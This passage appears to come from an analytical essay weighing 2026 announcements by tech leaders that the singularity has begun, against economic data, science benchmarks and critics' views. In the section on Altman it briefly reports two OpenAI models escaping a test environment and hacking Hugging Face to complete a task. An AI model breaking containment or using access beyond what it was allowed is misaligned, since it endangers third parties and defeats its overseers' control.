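Supporters of the software explosion reply that better software lets the same chips run more experiments. Choosing better experiments has a similar effect, and TasteVal is the most direct evidence for this so far. If AI researchers need less than half as much computing power to reach the same result, they can do more than twice as much research on the same chips. One such gain only postpones the bottleneck, but a gain that doubled every three months would keep postponing it for as long as the doubling continued. However, findings from small experiments do not always hold for large models, as developers learned from the first scaling laws. Any discovery that needs a full-sized training run to confirm it will still have to wait until enough chips are available.

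METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic in the next year, according to Lorica, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Even the complete analysis could not settle the value of r for fixed chips, because Anthropic's computing power was growing throughout the period. To measure that value, a company would have to keep computing power constant for part of its research for several months while its AI researchers improved, and see whether that part still sped up.

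## The 2026 announcements that the singularity has begun

By late 2026, METR and Anthropic had found signs that AI was speeding up AI research, but nobody had shown that the feedback was strong enough to cause runaway acceleration. Several technology leaders nevertheless announced that the singularity had begun. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026), published in *Fortune*, collected most of their statements. The table adds a later one by Sam Altman.

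| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Claim | What "singularity" means in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Elon Musk | We have entered it | Not specified |
| 25 July | Sam Altman, OpenAI | We are in it | The arrival of AI he once thought distant |
| 19 August | Patrick and John Collison, Stripe | It began on 1 January | A large change in long-run trends |
| 17 October | Jack Clark, Anthropic | It began this year | AI speeds up science until people struggle to keep up |
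| By November | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | We are in its "foothills" | Not specified |
| 6 December | Sam Altman, OpenAI | We are on its eve | Discovery too fast for people to foresee |

Musk and Hassabis specify no threshold, so nobody can test their remarks. Hassabis at least puts the main event in the future, but his foothills metaphor doesn't indicate how far away it is. The other claims are specific enough to compare with the speakers' own definitions.

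### Altman in July and December

In July, Altman told the podcast *Relentless* that "we are now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) defines the term as the threshold at which AI can improve itself. A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for material that would help them complete the test.

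Brian Jackson, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group, disputed Altman's claim in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. Jackson thinks a singularity would require AI that escapes human control, sets its own goals and can sustain itself. The models in the break-in were pursuing a task that people gave them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Jackson is right about the incident, but his test is stricter than the usual definitions. In Good's intelligence explosion, for example, machines could design better machines entirely on human orders. The break-in is also poor evidence of an intelligence explosion, because a model does not improve itself by hacking a company.

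Altman had described a much calmer singularity in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that exponential progress always looks vertical looking ahead and flat looking back, but that it is "one smooth curve". This is a fair description of an exponential, but the curve, like Kurzweil's, has no tipping point to show when the singularity starts. Altman also wrote that humanity was already past the event horizon. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that on this gradual view, people could take each new ability as another sign that the transformation has arrived.

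In an interview released on 6 December by a podcast from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Altman said that "we are on the eve of the singularity" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*). He now placed the singularity in the future rather than the present, although AI models had improved since July. In October, for example, OpenAI had published 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model, which addressed more than 370 open problems.

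Altman was most likely using the word loosely both times. If the singularity is the point at which AI improves itself without people, his December statement was more accurate and his July statement was premature. In the December interview, he described full recursive self-improvement as a button that nobody had yet pressed (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*).

Altman also gave a reason closer to Vinge's idea of an unforeseeable future. In the translated extracts in 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), he says that people in 2000 could predict 2020 quite accurately, and that people in 2020 could still roughly predict 2025, but that he cannot now say with confidence what will happen in 2029. If he is right, people could once predict twenty years ahead, then five, and now less than three. But he probably overstates how accurate the earlier predictions were. Few people in 2000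 expected smartphones or social media to matter as much as they did by 2020, and in early 2020 hardly anyone foresaw how people would be using chatbots five years later.

He also made many predictions about the world after 2029. He expected AI to end the common cold and make society far richer, and he thought people would look back in 20 or 30 years and be amazed at how badly we live now. He considered the order of future inventions unpredictable but the trend certain. This is a forecast of continued exponential growth, and it largely contradicts the claim that forecasting has stopped working.

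Part of Altman's confidence comes from hyper-scaling. He described leaderless swarms of AI agents working on one problem as a new dimension of the scaling laws. In his account, ten thousand agents drop an idea as soon as a better one appears and do not care who gets the credit, which human teams cannot manage. The scaling laws of 2020 were curves fitted to data, but he gave no comparable formula for how results improve with the number of agents.

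### Stripe and the number of new companies

In an August letter to investors, Stripe's founders, the Collison brothers, wrote that they had "decided" that the singularity began on 1 January (Stripe, 2026). They called the term fuzzy and perhaps overworked, and distanced themselves from the "millenarian forecasts" that often go with it. They meant only that long-run trends had changed sharply, above all the rate at which people start companies. Stripe processes online payments, so its founders see early which businesses are starting up and how much they earn. In the same letter, Stripe announced its largest acquisition so far, of OpenRouter, a service that connects software to AI models from many companies.

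Stripe told Kahn that the number of companies founded through Atlas, its service for setting up a corporation in Delaware, had more than doubled. It also said that new sign-ups to Stripe were up 50 percent on the year before, its biggest jump ever, and that the median business that joined in 2026 was earning 50 percent more than the median business of the 2025 group had at the same stage. Primack and Lawler (2026) report in *Scoop: Stripe says "the singularity" has begun* that Stripe's own revenue rose 41 percent in the first half of the year.

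These figures support the founders' modest definition, at least for Stripe's customers, but are weaker evidence about the whole economy. Kahn cites an analysis of US Census data by the Nasdaq Economic Institute, which found 20 percent more one-person firms since 2025 but hardly any increase in the formation of larger ones. The institute credits AI agents, which let one person do work that used to require employees. The national increase is much smaller than the one at Atlas, so part of Stripe's growth may come from founders choosing Stripe more often. Some of the new one-person firms may belong to people who lost their jobs.

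A rise on the previous year can also come from a single step. Suppose 100 businesses a month signed up throughout 2025, and 150 a month throughout 2026. Growth on the year before would be 50 percent in every month of 2026, but it would fall to zero in January 2027 if the number then stayed at 150. For exponential growth at the same rate, sign-ups would have to rise to 225 a month in 2027, and hyperbolic growth would require more. The Collisons wrote their letter less than eight months after the date they had chosen, which was too early to distinguish a step from a lasting rise in the growth rate.

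Even a lasting rise would not be a singularity in the older senses. Trammell and Korinek's mildest kind of growth change, a single move to a higher rate, would be enough to fit the letter's claim. It doesn't require AI that is more intelligent than people or that improves itself. A boom in new companies also accompanied the early internet. *the silicon god delusion*, a commentary on the letter, mocks its "gee-whizz tone" and complains of woolly notions stated as axioms. The tone is odd because the Collisons used a very dramatic word for a rather cautious claim about business statistics.

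### Clark at the International Monetary Fund

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most fully argued of these claims in a lecture to economists and officials at the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank in Bangkok. He published the text in issue 477 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2026). He described the singularity as a time when AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up, and said that 2026 had brought convincing evidence that it had begun. He then quoted Vinge, who wrote that greater-than-human intelligence would drive faster progress and described "a point where our models must be discarded".

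Clark's evidence was mainly scientific. He cited AI solutions to the Navier–Stokes problem, the Jacobian conjecture and several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Biologists had used AI to design viruses from scratch and to find drug candidates, and AI systems could increasingly operate laboratory equipment. He stressed that in most of these cases people had used the same general model rather than a separate program for each science.

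Tests of scientific ability support the same conclusion. In *Import AI 482*, a later issue, Clark describes a test in which AI agents had to measure the thermal properties of an unknown material with a simulator that might be wrong. When the simulator left out real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. In the lecture he cited two older tests. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, had risen from 8 percent in January 2025 to 67.7 percent, and the best score on FrontierMath had risen from 2 to 94 percent.

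His last piece of evidence was TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra at first scored in the high eighties. When the organisers looked into its mistakes, the experts who had set the problems found errors in several of their own answers, and Astra's score rose to 49 out of 50. This is an impressive result, but the review could only raise the score, because the organisers rechecked answers on which Astra and the experts disagreed. They would have missed any question that both had got wrong.

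All this is strong evidence that AI can do frontier work in some sciences. Clark's definition requires more, because it is about the speed of science as a whole. Direct evidence would be a rise in research productivity, such as more approved drugs for each billion dollars of research, but such a rise takes years to appear. Designing a drug faster does not shorten its trial. Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a lung drug designed with generative AI in September 2026, and Sanders reports that the trial is to enrol 320 patients over 52 weeks.

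Clark recognized this difficulty. He imagined a billion virtual scientists directed by the world's ten million human scientists, and warned that laboratories and drug trials would hold them back. A fixed number of chips creates the same kind of bottleneck for AI researchers.

His evidence falls further short of Vinge's definition, which requires intelligence greater than a human's. Shortly before the lecture, Clark's newsletter had covered Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test that asks, for example, whether a bookcase in a picture has room for more books. People scored 93.1 percent and the best AI model 53.6 percent. An AI that proves theorems but does much worse than people on such questions is closer to Schneider's "savant" than to Vinge's superhuman mind. In the same issue, Clark wrote that full recursive self-improvement was more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, so he did not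 think Good's intelligence explosion had started either.

He also used the kind of model Vinge expected people to discard. Anthropic's economists had calculated that US output could reach $44 trillion in 2030 if AI completed a wide range of tasks on its own and spread quickly. According to 财联社's *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026), output was slightly over $30 trillion at the time. Reaching $44 trillion in four years would take growth of about 10 percent a year, or less in real terms if the figure includes inflation. China grew at roughly that rate for three decades, but from a much poorer starting point. Such growth would be extraordinary for the United States, but output would still take about seven years to double, and Hanson had doubted whether even a doubling every two years would be fast enough for Vinge.

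Altman, by contrast, said in December that AI would push prices down so far that GDP might fall while people's quality of life rose a great deal. So two people who both think the singularity has begun or is about to begin disagree about whether GDP will rise or fall. Both could be describing the same world, because GDP measures what people pay for things, not how much they benefit from them. Neither a boom nor a slump in GDP would therefore settle whether they are right about the singularity.

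### What announcements can bring about

Sociologists have studied how promises about technology affect what people do for more than twenty years. Michalec (2025), in *Will the bubble burst?*, summarises their findings on collective excitement, which attracts money and new participants and puts pressure on everyone to respond quickly, but also clouds judgement and hides who holds power. Michalec gives the example of politicians in the United States, Britain and Hong Kong who announced civil service cuts in the name of automation before anyone knew whether AI could do the work.

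She also draws on a definition of buzzwords as terms that are powerful because they combine a vague meaning with a strong emotional pull. "Singularity" fits this very well. An investor can take it to mean rising revenue and an official a loss of control, and each may feel that the speaker was addressing them.

A promise can also help make itself true, as Moore's law did by giving engineers a number to reach by a certain date. An announcement that the singularity has begun might likewise lead companies to buy AI systems and governments to approve power stations, and the extra investment would speed up AI. But neither Stripe's founders nor Clark set a comparable target, so their claims can raise enthusiasm but not coordinate anyone's work.

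The political scientist Sheila Jasanoff uses the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a vision of a desirable future that a group shares, institutions support and people act out in public. A chief executive's remark on a podcast does not yet fit that definition, but a lecture to hundreds of finance officials comes closer, particularly if their governments start to plan for what they heard. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites earlier research on AI policy in China, the United States, France and Germany, which found that all four governments described AI as inevitable and disruptive. The researchers thought this could lock a country in, because investments have to earn returns and people expect governments to keep their promises.

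Oldenburg and Papyshev analysed a founding text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute fears human extinction, the investor Marc Andreessen wants to accelerate development, and the Distributed AI Research Institute concentrates on present harms. They conclude that narratives from all three camps present the path of AI as more or less fixed, which narrows the choice of policies. Because they studied only one text per camp, they can show how such arguments work but not how much they influence governments.

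The 2026 announcements do not fit these camps neatly. Clark told the IMF that getting through the singularity would take "unusual and serious rules" for AI and the companies building it. He wanted the strictest human oversight in biology and extreme care with AI that does AI research, and he called restraint the hardest and noblest human quality. On a podcast run by Andreessen's firm, Altman called himself a natural-born accelerationist who had reluctantly come to support limits. He was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people, and he wanted the leading companies to agree on how fast and how far to let it go.

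### Inevitability and the end of the world

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier has long objected to talk of the singularity as something that simply happens. In *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), he argued that people build technology and supply its data, and that when a society speaks as if machines advanced on their own, it takes credit, income and responsibility away from those people. On this view, "the singularity is here" is misleading even if every fact behind it is correct, because it presents decisions by a few companies as a natural event.

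The objection applies more to some of the 2026 statements than to others. The Collisons "decided to take the phase change seriously", as one might respond to a change in the market, although Stripe was helping to cause it by supplying AI companies. Clark was more careful, calling himself both a narrator of what is happening in AI and one of the people behind it, and he wrote of his own culpability. Much of his lecture was about choices, including whether to slow AI development.

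Vinge's argument from competition is the main reply to Lanier, but it implies that the outcome is hard to avoid, not inevitable. It also supports the shared limits Altman asked for, which make sense only if people can still choose.

In *Black Mass* (2007), the philosopher John Gray argued that modern utopian movements inherited the Christian expectation that history will end in a sudden transformation. He applied a similar idea to Kurzweil in *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), a book about attempts to use science to escape death. The resemblance is clear in Kurzweil's case, because he expects people to overcome the limits of their bodies by merging with machines. In his December interview, Altman made a somewhat similar promise of a world without colds, which people in a few decades will find hard to compare with ours.

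Gray's comparison fits Stripe's letter badly and Vinge only in part. Believers in the end times usually expect salvation, whereas Vinge thought that superhuman machines might well exterminate humanity. The history of a belief is also weak evidence of whether it is true. Warnings of nuclear war also resemble stories of the apocalypse, yet nuclear weapons exist. The comparison is most useful as a warning about dates, because a claim that people would keep believing after any deadline passed is not a forecast. People who expect a transformation can keep the belief and move the deadline, as Altman did within five months.

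### Bender on the term "artificial intelligence"

The linguist Emily Bender thinks the trouble starts with an older phrase, "artificial intelligence". Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, writes that the computer scientist John McCarthy coined it for a grant proposal in 1955. He and his co-authors needed a label that would cover quite different projects, appeal to a funder and set them apart from cybernetics, a neighbouring field. She says it was a marketing term from the start, and thinks it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. In her account, programs that predict how proteins fold, play chess and write text are separate systems, and the common name lets companies use the fluency of chatbots to sell all the others.

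She also calls AI a parlour trick. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a simple program that turned its users' statements into questions, and was shocked that people confided in it. Bender argues that readers can only make sense of language by imagining a mind behind it, so they imagine one even when there is none. Researchers have promised too much before, and funding for AI fell after critical reports in the United States in 1966 and Britain in 1973.

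Her history is a good reason to ask what exactly is accelerating when someone announces a singularity in "AI". But her account no longer fits the leading models of 2026. Clark's examples come largely from general models that work in several sciences, the kind of generality she says the label falsely suggests. And when a computer checks a proof line by line, the result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof, or on whether a reader imagines a mind behind it.

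Her argument that automation lets people shift responsibility for decisions onto machines is harder to dismiss. ABC News reported in July that OpenAI's technology had hacked another company "on its own". That was a reasonable summary, but OpenAI had built the models, designed the test and run the environment that failed to contain them. If people regard such an incident as a sign of the singularity, they may spend less time asking who should have prevented it.

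### Money and motives

Everyone in the table benefits if people believe that AI is changing the world quickly. Musk, Altman, Clark and Hassabis represent companies that develop competing AI models. Clark's fortune was $15.5 billion in September, according to 字母榜's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026). When he spoke in Bangkok, Anthropic was preparing to go public in November, and its expected valuation had reportedly fallen recently from about $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion.

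Stripe's interest was unusually direct. It paid more than $8 billion for OpenRouter, mostly in its own shares, according to Primack and Lawler. The higher investors value Stripe, the fewer shares it needs for such a purchase. Its founders also used the letter to explain why the company should stay private at such a moment. Dina (2026) reports in *Stripe, ‘a central cog’ in business AI, eyes a $200bn+ valuation* that a share sale in February had valued Stripe at $159 billion, and that by November the next one looked likely to value it at more than $200 billion.

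A speaker's profit motive makes a claim less informative, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the singularity has begun. If a chief executive would announce it with a probability of 90 percent if it were true and 45 percent if it were not, the announcement should raise the listener's estimate to 33 percent. If the probability of an announcement would be 90 percent either way, the listener learns nothing about AI from it, so the estimate should stay at 20 percent rather than fall.

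The announcements are best judged by evidence that does not depend on the speaker, such as census data on new firms and computer-checked proofs. Stripe's private figures and Anthropic's economic model deserve more caution, since outsiders cannot easily examine them.

The limits that OpenAI and Anthropic call for could cost them a lot of money, and people often trust a statement more if it goes against the speaker's interests. But common limits would also bind their rivals, so a company already ahead may lose little. Critics have interests too. Michalec jokes about becoming a "hype (wo)man" while announcing that she and her colleagues have won a grant for a conference on hype.

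### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offered the best-known alternative to the language of the singularity in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, because both changed the world over decades while people and institutions remained in control.

Narayanan and Kapoor's central distinction is between what AI can do and how far people have come to rely on it. Inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting organisations to change how they work are separate steps that happen at different speeds. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric power, because owners first had to redesign buildings and workflows that had developed around a central steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor also cited a survey from August 2024 in which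 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

This explains some of the 2026 evidence well. One would expect a surge of one-person companies if individuals can adopt AI agents at once while large organisations need years to reorganise. Clark's worry that drug trials will hold back new medicines is close to their argument. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) similarly calls the economic payoff of AI-driven science uncertain and cites IMF staff who expect it to depend on infrastructure and adoption.

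The essay looks weaker on what AI itself can do. Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI could leave people far behind in few real-world intellectual tasks, as it had in chess. They predicted, for example, that it would not clearly outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They did not anticipate that a single model would address hundreds of open problems in mathematics within months. Mathematics may be a special case, because a program can check the answer and no institution has to change before a proof is valid.

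Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, who expect superhuman AI much sooner, replied in July 2025 with *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They pointed out that doctors, lawyers and programmers had taken up chatbots quickly, often without waiting for their employers' permission. Their more important objection was that slow adoption outside the AI companies would not prevent an intelligence explosion inside them. A company that uses AI to improve AI needs no approval from hospitals or banks, and it can reorganise its research in months. Claude's fast-growing share of Anthropic's research is the kind of rapid adoption they had in mind.

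Narayanan and Kapoor answered some of their critics in a guide to the essay in September 2025. They wrote that a normal technology can still be disruptive and hard to predict, and that people often confuse having access to an AI tool with using it for serious work. They also regarded their position as a separate worldview, not a compromise between believing in superintelligence and dismissing AI.

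In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built "strong AGI", meaning, roughly, AI that can do almost anything people can. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived and spread in the near future. Both sides expected AI to master most existing tests soon but thought it might still fail at everyday tasks, much as GPT-6 Astra did a year later with pictures of bookcases. Both thought a secret intelligence explosion inside a company would be bad, and that governments should watch for one.
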